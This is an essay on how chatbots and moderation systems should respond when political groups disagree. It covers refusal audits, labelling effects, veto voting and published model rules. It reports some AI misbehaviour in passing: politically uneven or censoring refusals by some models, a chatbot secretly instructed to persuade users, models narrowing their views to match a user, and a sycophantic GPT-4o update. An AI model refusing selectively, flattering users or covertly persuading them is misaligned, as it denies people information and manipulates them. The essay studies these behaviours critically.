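In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested six AI systems with 7,500 scripted conversations, randomly assigning each user's political identity. On abortion, Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with anyone else, though it didn't move towards their views. Timoneda counted answers that took no position as refusals, so many of these users may still have received information. An earlier audit that Timoneda cites found a larger difference,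 with Google's chatbot refusing 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19% of those asked in English.

Training can produce uneven refusals by accident, so they don't prove a political motive. But sometimes the motive is clearer, and silence that protects a government from criticism isn't neutral even in intent. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu found substantially higher refusal rates in models from China than in models from elsewhere, and they treat this as a form of government censorship.

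A choice is neutral in effect if it helps or harms the groups equally. Silence is not neutral in the rent example, and would be only if the default suited both groups about equally. Often nobody can calculate the effect of silence. If a chatbot declines to answer a voter's question, for example, the result depends on where the voter looks next. Fisher and colleagues point out that a refusal could prevent members of a minority from learning their rights.

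Finally, a choice is neutral in justification if the reasons for it don't assume that either side is right. The council could defend its rule of acting only with both groups' approval without saying whether rent caps are good or bad. Silence can therefore be neutral in intent and justification even if it gives one group everything it wants. But the tenants could ask why the cap should expire when the groups disagree, and the council would need a neutral answer to that too.

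### What readers infer from a missing label

Silence can also change what people believe. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether warnings on some false headlines make other headlines more believable. A reader who sees a headline without a warning might think fact-checkers have approved it, when they may never have looked at it.

This can be a reasonable inference. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a probability *p* of being true, and that fact-checkers label a share *c* of false headlines and never label a true one. If the headline has no label, the reader's probability should rise to

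*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

If a headline has a 50% chance of being true and fact-checkers label 75% of false headlines, the chance rises to 80% when the headline has no label. If they label only 5% of false headlines, it rises to 51%. A missing label is therefore most misleading when readers think a system checks far more than it does.

In the first study, 5,271 Americans judged the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half saw no warnings, and the other half saw "disputed" warnings on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants who saw no warnings rated the accuracy of false headlines at 0.220 on average. Those who saw warnings rated the labelled false headlines at 0.187 and the unlabelled ones at 0.229. There was an implied truth effect, but it was tiny, and the warnings still reduced average belief in false headlines.

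A second study by the same team found larger effects on sharing. The researchers told 1,568 people that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and asked which ones they would consider sharing.

| Headline | No labels in use | "False" labels in use |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a label | – | 16.1% |
| False, without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% |

A third set of participants saw "true" labels as well as "false" ones, so a missing label could only mean that nobody had checked the headline. The implied truth effect disappeared, and these participants were slightly less willing to share unlabelled headlines than those who saw no labels at all. This is good evidence that the effect comes from not knowing why a label is missing.

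The second study replicated the first with different people, more headlines and a more obvious warning. But fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of its headlines, a far larger share than any platform can check, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

A missing Community Note is also ambiguous, and Andreou and Sirivianos worry that unlabelled posts may look verified in communities with little coverage. X publishes 7.76% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.85% overall. When the researchers held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, so the low rate seems to come from a lack of raters rather than unusual disagreement among Greek speakers.

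### How ranking can hide a whole topic

A system that uses bridging to rank posts can make a topic less visible without blocking any posts. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that a simple bridging rule can improve the quality of the top-ranked websites but can also push down links about controversial topics.

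Suppose a feed has room for ten links. Dozens of gardening links have at least 80% approval on both sides of politics, while the best link about abortion has only 45% on one side. A rule that ranks each link by its approval on the side that likes it less fills the feed with gardening links. The rule excludes the abortion link because of its subject, even if it is the fairest piece ever written on abortion.

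Saying nothing may be meant to be neutral, but its effect probably isn't. People who want to change a law need others to discuss it, so silence hurts them more than it hurts people who are content with the law.

Milli and colleagues suggest taking topics into account when ranking. A platform could reserve some places for each topic and use bridging only to choose among links on the same topic. Deciding how many places each topic gets would be a political choice, but at least the platform could publish it.

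### How people react when a chatbot refuses

A chatbot's refusal is more visible than a missing note. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans a series of 18 questions with pre-written AI responses. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. About half the answers were false, and participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

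People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false answers, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated false answers less accurate than correct ones. Satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2. When refusals were rare, briefly explaining that the system had found too little information or conflicting information raised this to 1.9, but explanations made no significant difference when refusals were more frequent.

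Participants in the experiment also judged the system's answers about equally accurate whether or not it had refused other questions. This was a test for something close to an implied truth effect, in which users would infer from refusals that the system answers only when it is sure, and so trust its other answers more. Refusing some questions therefore may not make a chatbot's political answers look verified, though Nahar and colleagues deliberately left out politics.

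Refusals can also end a conversation. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used real chat logs to compare cases where a model refused a request with cases where the same model answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 model-dataset combinations with precise estimates, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Most of the models are now old, and the analysis covered only requests that a safety filter had rated as at least slightly risky.

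*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 480 people, found that giving general information without the harmful details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But people may understand why a chatbot won't explain how to make a weapon and still suspect it of hiding something when it won't answer a question about abortion, so the study doesn't show how people interpret a political refusal. Researchers could test this by giving people on both sides of an issue the same refusal and asking which side they think it favours.

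### The case for abstaining

Public-reason liberals defend the default on principle. They hold that because people are free and equal, nobody has authority over others without a justification that those others have reason to accept. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), the philosopher Gerald Gaus argues that a proposed rule has authority over a person only if that person has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no binding rule on the matter. Otherwise, people remain free to act as before.

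Gaus's approach has the same structure as the search for a mutually acceptable response, with "no binding rule" as the default. On this view, the fact that silence benefits the landlords is not an objection. If the council can't justify a rent cap to them, it has no right to impose one, however much the tenants would gain. Gaus accepted that his approach favours less government coercion, and thought this was justified.

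Gaus's test concerns what people have reason to accept, which may differ from how they vote. A landlord who would benefit from a one-year extension but rejects it to get a better deal hasn't shown that the extension is unjustified. A system that counts only approval therefore gives holdouts more power than Gaus would.

Abstaining is also sensible if a system doesn't know enough to answer. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) describes models that declined to give percentages for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, often because they couldn't make an accurate prediction. Since people may prefer a false answer to a refusal, a company that aims only to satisfy users will make its systems answer too often.

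The scale of these systems is another reason for caution. Suppose ten million people consult one chatbot before an election, and its slant changes 1% of their votes. That moves 100,000 votes in the same direction. If the same people instead used a hundred sources of equal size, each with an unrelated slant, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical net change would be about 10,000 votes.

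The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the time of the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots for political information. A chatbot may influence these people even if nobody intends it to. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events can change readers' social and political opinions.

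Chatbots may also sway political views less than many people fear. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for political positions during ordinary use changed opinions very little. One reason may be that many people avoid political content when they can. But the researchers point out that a chatbot has the most opportunity to persuade when users raise politics themselves, and those are the conversations in which abstention matters most.

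Taking sides could also make people trust a chatbot less on other subjects. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people given a strong warning that a chatbot was politically biased found it less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less.

### Why the default also needs a justification

The public-reason argument is strongest for rules that people have to obey, but nobody has to obey a chatbot. A user who asks about rent caps can ignore the answer, and withholding it may interfere with the user's freedom more than giving it would. A note on someone else's post is closer to an exercise of power, because the author can't refuse it. But the note leaves the post in place and adds to what readers know.

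The argument also assumes that the default is a fair starting point. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein challenged this kind of assumption in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), about a 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law limiting bakers' working hours. In Sunstein's account, the Court treated the existing rules of property and contract as a natural baseline, so limiting hours looked like taking the workers' side and enforcing the existing rules looked like doing nothing. But judges and legislatures had made those rules too, and the rules also favoured some people over others.

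The tenants could make the same argument. A landlord's freedom to raise the rent depends on courts that will evict anyone who doesn't pay, so the state is still involved in the dispute if the cap expires. A follower of Gaus could reply that property rules must pass the same test, and that nearly everyone has reason to prefer some system of property to none. This is a good reply to someone who wants to abolish property, but it doesn't show that a system without rent caps is the right default, because a system with them would also be better than none.

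The default on a social network is even harder to present as natural. Before anyone considers a note, the company's software has already set how widely the post is shown, and leaving the post without a note keeps that setting. The company could have chosen a different default, such as limiting the spread of disputed posts.

The concern about scale applies to silence too. If one chatbot refuses to tell ten million people how to register to vote, its refusals all have effects in the same direction, just as biased answers would. Doubt about the system's competence is a better reason for silence, but it doesn't apply when the system has reliable evidence. In the Los Angeles election case, for example, the official record settled whether a candidate had received votes.

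Sunstein's argument means that designers can't defend silence merely by calling it inaction. They should say what happens when the system stays silent, and explain to the group disadvantaged by this outcome why it is still a reasonable starting point. The argument doesn't show that a given default is wrong, and any alternative would need a justification as well.

### Silence, a refusal or a notice

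A system that abstains can give no explanation, announce that it won't answer, or report that the groups didn't agree. Each gives the reader different information.

| Form | What it tells the reader | What the reader may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained silence | Nothing | The claim has passed a check |
| Announced refusal | The system won't answer | The question is improper or has no answer |
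| Notice of no agreement | The system looked for agreement and didn't find it | The evidence is evenly balanced |

Unexplained silence is the hardest kind of silence to defend when readers know that a system labels some false claims, because they can take a missing label as a sign that a claim is true (the implied truth effect). It is also the hardest kind for outsiders to examine, since they can't tell whether the silence was deliberate or due to a shortage of raters.

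An announced refusal avoids this confusion, but its effect may depend on the reason it gives. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates refusals that give no reason from those that cite inability, company policy or ethics. Citing inability puts the responsibility on the system, citing policy puts it on the company, and citing ethics puts it on the user for asking. In a test of 16 models on 200 harmful requests, most models mainly cited ethics. Citing ethics in reply to an ordinary political question would be insulting. If a company has told its chatbot not to take positions on abortion, the refusal should cite that rule so that users know whom to criticize.

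Outright refusals of political requests are fairly uncommon. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) found rates from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Grok 4.3 among five leading models. Chatbots may be more reluctant when asked for their own opinion. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions on two political quizzes.

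A notice of no agreement is the most informative of the three if it is accurate. It should show whether too few people rated the note or many people on both sides rated it and disagreed. It should make clear that the search failed, without implying that agreement is impossible. On a question of fact, it should make clear that it describes the raters' opinions, not the strength of the evidence.

Readers may take even a careful notice that people disagreed about correcting a post as a mild warning against the post. A faction could exploit this by proposing corrections to accurate posts and having its members approve them, knowing that the other side would reject them. Showing the notice only to readers who ask whether anyone has checked the post would make this tactic less rewarding, but most readers would then see neither a correction nor an explanation, as before.

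## What to say when no response can pass

Telling people that the groups don't agree leaves them without an answer. The council still has to decide whether to close its street, and a voter may still want to know whether the count was honest. If a system has good reason to think that no response can satisfy every group, it can give the response that the groups reject least, offer several responses, or state the evidence even though one group rejects it.

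### Voting by veto

Suppose two voters must choose one of three options. The first ranks them a, b, c and the second ranks them c, b, a. If each can strike out one option, the first strikes out c, the second strikes out a, and b remains.

The economist Dennis Mueller proposed this method, voting by veto, in 1978. Each voter makes one proposal, and the status quo is also an option. The voters then take turns striking out the option they like least. There is one more option than voters, so exactly one remains, and nobody gets their last choice. But the order of turns can matter. If two voters ranked the options a, b, c and b, a, c, whoever went first would strike out c, and the other would then strike out the first voter's favourite.

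In 1981 Hervé Moulin removed the turns by giving vetoes to coalitions. The proportional veto core is the set of options left after every coalition may block a share of them in proportion to its size. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give the formula. With *n* voters and *m* options, a coalition *T* can veto

*v*(*T*) = ⌈*m* × |*T*| / *n*⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. A coalition blocks an option if all its members prefer some set of options to it, and they have enough vetoes to strike out everything outside that set. Moulin proved that at least one option always survives.

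Suppose 60 people rank the options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. A majority vote selects a, the last choice of 40 people. Under the formula, each group gets one veto. The 60 veto c, the 40 veto a, and b wins. Ianovski and Kondratev point out that the better choice depends on what the vote is for. If it elects a president, b would face constant opposition from 60% of the public, but if it settles an armed conflict, choosing a would be unlikely to stop the violence.

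The method protects a minority only if the minority is large enough to veto an option. With *m* options, a veto takes more than 1/*m* of the voters, so a tenth of the population has no veto until there are at least 11 options.

It also doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the winner acceptable. In the first example, both voters may think b is worse than no response. A system can catch this by adding "no response" to the list of options. If each voter ranks it just below their favourite, both prefer it to b. There are now four options and the voters have three vetoes between them, so they strike out everything else and "no response" wins.

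On a yes-or-no question, the method often can't help. If two voters disagree over "p" and "not p", each has ⌈2 × 1/2⌉ − 1 = 0 vetoes, so the method can't choose between the answers. With more voters, a coalition needs over half of them to veto either answer, so the method becomes majority rule, and on a question of fact the more common belief wins. With two voters, adding a third option, "the evidence is unclear", would give each voter one veto and make that option win, however clear the evidence was.

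More than one option often survives on other questions too. When Ianovski and Kondratev simulated 200 voters who ranked ten options at random, 56% of the options were in the core on average. Real preferences aren't random, but a system will usually need another rule to choose among the remaining options. One rule that treats all voters alike is veto by consumption. Each voter "eats" their lowest-ranked remaining option at the same speed, and the option that lasts longest wins.

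Many consensus systems collect approvals instead of rankings, and converting approvals into rankings can produce a winner that nobody approves. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with options a, b, c and d and three voters who approve {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. If software fills in the rest of each ranking arbitrarily, it may put d last for the first voter, c last for the second and b last for the third. Options b, c and d are then each vetoed, so a wins.

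Halpern and colleagues propose a guarantee based directly on approvals. If every member of a coalition approves at least a share *s* of the options, and the coalition includes more than 1 − *s* of the voters, the winner must be an option that at least one member approves. A coalition whose members each approve half the options therefore needs more than half the voters. Choosing the option with the most approvals gives this protection only to coalitions with more than 1/(1 + *s*) of the voters, or two-thirds in the same example. The proposed guarantee rewards people for approving more options, which might discourage holdouts.

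### Vetoes over unlimited drafts

A language model can keep writing new drafts, so there is no fixed number of options to divide among coalitions. In March 2026, Chooi and colleagues extended the veto core to this case by measuring options as a share of what the generator would write. A coalition with a share *x* of the voters blocks a statement if all its members prefer to it a set of statements that makes up more than

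1 − *x* + ε

of the generator's output. The ε is a tolerance that makes blocking slightly harder. With a tolerance of 5%, a coalition of 30% must agree that statements making up more than 75% of the output are better. Without a tolerance, every statement might be blocked, for example if all voters agreed that each draft in an endless series was worse than the next. With one, statements making up at least a share ε of the output always survive.

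For a 5% tolerance and 95% confidence, 60 random drafts are enough to include a surviving statement, but identifying it is much harder. The researchers' method draws a large set of drafts, asks a randomly chosen voter to remove the worst, and repeats this until one is left. By their formula, this takes about 48,000 drafts, regardless of the population's size. They also prove that the number of drafts any method needs in the worst case is roughly proportional to one over the square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many drafts.

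The proof that so many are needed also shows a weakness. Suppose voters are evenly split between two statements, and the generator writes the first slightly more often. Half the voters can then block the second, but the other half can't block the first, so the system has to estimate accurately which one the generator writes more often. If the statements are "p" and "not p", the result depends on the language model's habits even though the voters are tied. Chooi and colleagues say voters should find the choice of generator broadly acceptable, but groups that distrust each other may disagree about that too.

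Their experiments needed far fewer drafts than the worst case. They used GPT-5-mini to simulate 100 voters and write 100 statements on each of six topics, then gave each voting rule a random 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They scored each winning statement by the smallest tolerance at which no coalition of the full 100 voters could block it, so 0 is the best score.

| Rule | Abortion | Health care |
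|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count (points for each rank) | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze (majority votes between pairs) | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule, which Tessler and colleagues chose partly because adding exact copies of a statement doesn't change the result. Chooi and colleagues object that this property can be harmful. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule selects it. Under the veto core, any group of more than 1% of voters who all prefer the neutral statements could block the insult.

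This is a strong argument in principle, but the measured difference is small. Schulze's average score on abortion was about one percentage point worse than the veto-based rule's. Even a random choice scored well on health care, so a good score may not mean much. And because simulated voters ranked the statements, we can't tell from the experiment whether real people would find the winning statements less objectionable. The veto core's sensitivity to copies is also a drawback, because anyone who can make the generator repeat one side's view can give that side more power.

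The experiments provide better evidence against letting a language model guess. When all the simulated voters were conservative, statements that GPT wrote from the topic alone averaged 0.28 on abortion, worse than choosing a statement at random (0.18). When GPT was also given descriptions of the voters, the average fell to 0.11. The veto-based rule scored 0.001.

### Raising the lowest approval rate

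A system can also find the least-rejected response by using the simplest bridging score, the lowest approval rate in any group, and picking the highest scorer even if it falls below the threshold. This rule gives a small group much more power than the veto core does. Suppose 20 people in a population of 1,000 count as a group. They reject nine drafts that the other 980 people like, and unanimously approve a tenth that only 25% of the others approve. The tenth draft wins with a lowest approval rate of 25%. Under the veto core, 2% of the population is too small a share to veto any of ten drafts, so the group couldn't have eliminated the popular ones.

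On a yes-or-no question, comparing the lowest rates produces an answer, but for a poor reason. If 10% of the opponents of "p" can tolerate it and 8% of its supporters can tolerate "not p", "p" wins because its opponents are slightly more tolerant.

The rule's main advantage is producing a number people can understand. Whichever rule a system uses, it should report the winning draft's approval in every group, so that a draft most people reject doesn't look like a consensus.

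### A representative set of statements

A system can publish several statements instead of forcing everyone into one compromise. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a method that chooses a fixed number of statements so that each represents an equal share of the people.

To choose five statements for 100 people, the method first looks for the statement and group of 20 people for which the lowest rating in the group is highest. It assigns those 20 people to the statement, sets them aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 80. In the experiment, a language model wrote the statements and predicted the ratings.

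If the model does both perfectly, there is no statement, written or unwritten, that 20 people would all rate above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below it. If there were, all 20 would still have been available when the first of them was assigned a statement, so the search could have chosen the one they prefer. Whatever it chose instead must have been rated above that level by all 20 people assigned to it, including that first person, who therefore can't have rated their assigned statement below it.

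The researchers asked 100 US residents about abortion and produced five statements from their answers. They then surveyed 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each statement. Eighty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is a striking result for a topic on which many groups have no mutually acceptable policy, but it measures how well people recognized their own view, not whether they would accept anyone else's.

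The set also shows roughly how common each view is, since a view held by 60% of people gets about three of the five statements. But a view held by 15% isn't guaranteed one. Publishing ten statements would guarantee it a place but make the set longer to read. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), lets statements use different amounts of a fixed budget, and proves weaker guarantees that apply when the model's drafts and predictions are inexact.

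This method is useful for informing a council about public opinion, but it doesn't determine what the council should do. It is also unsuitable on its own for questions of fact, because a false belief held by a fifth of the population would get a statement.

### Covering every reasonable view

A chatbot can instead describe several views in one response. Researchers call a response Overton-pluralistic if it includes every reasonable answer to the question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that are acceptable in public debate. Unlike a representative set, an Overton-pluralistic response gives a rare view the same standing as a common one.

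Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how well eight models do this. They asked 1,208 Americans about 60 questions of value, three questions each. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's, and rated how well each model's answer represented them from 1 to 5. Software then grouped people by their votes, much as Polis does. A model's answer covered a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4, and its score was

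coverage = views covered / all views found

On gun control, for example, the researchers found six views. An answer that covered only stricter laws (favored by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each view were weighted by its share of participants, the same answer would score about 0.66.

Average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. A model that covered exactly one view per question would have scored 0.17, so the models usually represented more than one view but missed most of them. Even when a view counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score was only 0.69. When the researchers weighted views by their number of supporters, all but one model scored below 0.52, the score for always covering the largest group's view. The researchers suggest that people who share a view may disagree about whether an answer represents it.

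The eight models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The problems of grouping people by votes also affect the scores, since software that found fewer groups would have produced different scores.

Covering more views may not make an answer seem neutral. On 15 political questions, models with higher coverage tended to be the ones that people in another study judged more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but the conflict is plausible because a bland, centrist answer may represent few people even if it offends few.

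Coverage is also easy to inflate, because a model could list every position it can generate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the listed views that people hold or consider defensible. If people hold six views and an answer lists ten, five of which are among the six, its coverage is 83% but its validity is 50%. The paper adds that whoever judges which views are defensible helps determine the result.

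That judgment is hardest for factual claims. Under the definition Poole-Dayan and colleagues use, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A popular false claim about an election would meet the second condition. A system should use this format for values and uncertain predictions, and apply only the first condition to factual claims.

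Some models may also be unable to present the full range of political positions. *POW* (2025) tested which ones models would argue for when asked. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for economically right-wing and socially liberal positions. The range widened in successive versions of Meta's Llama models, to as much as 50% of the political map.

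### Answers fitted to the user

If each user gets a separate answer, each answer has to satisfy only one group. The system could tell people who distrust the Los Angeles count that it was rigged and tell everyone else that it was honest. Both groups might approve, and a system that measured only approval would record this as a complete success.

Giving people different answers would solve the problem of acceptance by giving up on a shared answer. Two neighbours could no longer use the system to settle an argument, and neither would know that the other had received the opposite answer. With a representative set of statements, everyone at least sees the same disagreement.

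Models can drift towards this without being told to. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* finds that models cover a narrower range of views once users reveal their beliefs. People who have already made up their minds may therefore see fewer arguments against their view.

Personalization is much less risky if it changes the presentation but not the findings. Someone who distrusts county officials could get the same account of the vote count as everyone else, supported by an independent data feed or a review from an official on their own side. A tenant and a landlord could get different practical advice about the same law. Designers could check this by having auditors ask one question as several kinds of user, list the factual claims in each answer, and look for contradictions. The auditors should also look for omissions, since two answers can mislead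 in opposite directions even if every sentence in both is true.

### Stating the evidence or pointing to a procedure

If the evidence is strong, a system can state it and note that one group disagrees. In the Los Angeles case, it could say that every candidate gained votes in every update, explain how the data feed produced the misleading screenshot, and link to the county's records. Readers can check such an answer, which they can't do with a compromise chosen for the approval it would get.

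How strong the evidence should be depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a correct statement does an amount of good *b*, a wrong one does an amount of harm *h*, and silence does neither. Stating the claim is worthwhile if the probability that it is true is above

*h* / (*b* + *h*)

If a wrong correction does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should be more than 90% sure it is right before making a correction. A group's rejection can be a reason to recheck the evidence, especially if the group has relevant knowledge. But if the recheck finds nothing wrong, the rejection alone shouldn't block the answer.

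The weakness is that someone has to judge the evidence, and the group that rejects the answer may also distrust that judge. People might eventually stop using a system that often contradicts them, but nobody has tested this well enough to justify withholding accurate answers.

Evidence can't settle how much risk of injury justifies a loss of trade, or who should get a limited budget. For such questions, a system can point to a procedure with the authority to decide, such as a council vote, a court or a lottery that both sides accept in advance. It can explain who decides, when, and how to object or appeal, without having to take a side on the substance. People may accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure is fair.

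Referring people to a procedure works poorly if they dispute the procedure itself. Telling someone who thinks an election was rigged to trust the election office won't help much, though telling them how to request a recount might. No procedure can settle some questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, even if a legislature can decide whether it is legal. A procedure can also reach a false conclusion about facts, so the system should still report the evidence.

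### What developers and the US government require

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in the Model Spec. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists two relevant rules from a 2025 version: the assistant should assume an objective point of view, and it should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. OpenAI encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions as long as the model doesn't promote an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 update clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters because a user may ask why a candidate received no votes when the candidate received some.

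None of these rules requires every group to approve an answer. But the list describes both rules as "user-level", a low level in OpenAI's order of authority, so objectivity is only a default that developers and users can ask to change. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* objects that OpenAI is naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" can be separated from controversy. This criticism is fair, because the groups' dispute is often about which facts are important.

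Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to the distinctions needed here. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people across political divides and normally keeps personal opinions on divisive issues private. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it.

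In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to include these principles in contracts. The order has no rule for cases where one party regards an accurate answer as partisan. It also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which is a contested description. The rules cover only government purchases, but a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers.

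Different tests of compliance measure different things. In November 2025, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of similar requests written from opposing political perspectives, and a language model judged whether the two answers to each pair were equally helpful.

| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
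| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

These models are now old, and the differences among the top four are small. The test helps detect a model that writes a good essay for one side and a poor one for the other. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that misled both sides equally could get a perfect score. It also doesn't show what people on either side thought of the answers, which Stray and colleagues measured.

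OpenAI has published more general evidence on how well its models follow its rules. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that they did so significantly better than its best system of the previous May, with much room left to improve. OpenAI grades answers with a language model that is given the rules and a short guide for each test question. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of several developers, found significant gaps between published rules and model behaviour. It cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's rules prohibit. Sycophancy is especially harmful on contested questions, because it can lead a model to give each side a different answer instead of one shared answer.

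### Matching the output to the cause

The best output depends on why the groups can't agree and on a value judgment that the groups may not share. For example, someone who thinks no rule is legitimate without everyone's consent would choose silence over a compromise that many people reject. Designers should publish these judgments so that people can object to the policy without having to guess it from individual answers.

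| Cause of the impasse | Output to try first | Value judgment behind it |
|---|---|---|
| One group rejects a fact despite strong evidence | State the evidence and note the disagreement | Accuracy matters more than every group's approval |
| The evidence on a fact is weak | Give a range of probabilities and say what would settle the question | Admitting uncertainty matters more than giving a definite answer |
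| The groups' demands exceed a fixed amount | Point to a procedure, or a lottery if the good is indivisible | A fair process can justify a loss |
| The groups disagree along several axes | Issue the least-rejected response, with its approval in each group | Avoiding anyone's worst outcome matters more than giving most people their favourite |
| A group refuses to trade a sacred value | Describe the disagreement, or publish a representative set of statements | Nobody should have to endorse what they consider a betrayal |
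| The groups accept some claims but not the conclusion | Publish the agreed parts and the disputed claims together | A partial answer is worth giving if it doesn't hide the dispute |
| A user wants to understand a dispute about values | Cover the range of reasonable views | Helping people judge for themselves matters more than guiding them to one answer |
| A group seems to be holding out | Hold one final vote, then use a procedure that no group can block alone | Refusing an acceptable response shouldn't earn a better one |
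| The result depends on how the designer divides people into groups | Report the result under several partitions | Designers shouldn't decide alone whose objections count |
| The system lacks the knowledge to answer | Stay silent and explain why | Avoiding unfounded influence matters more than satisfying the user |
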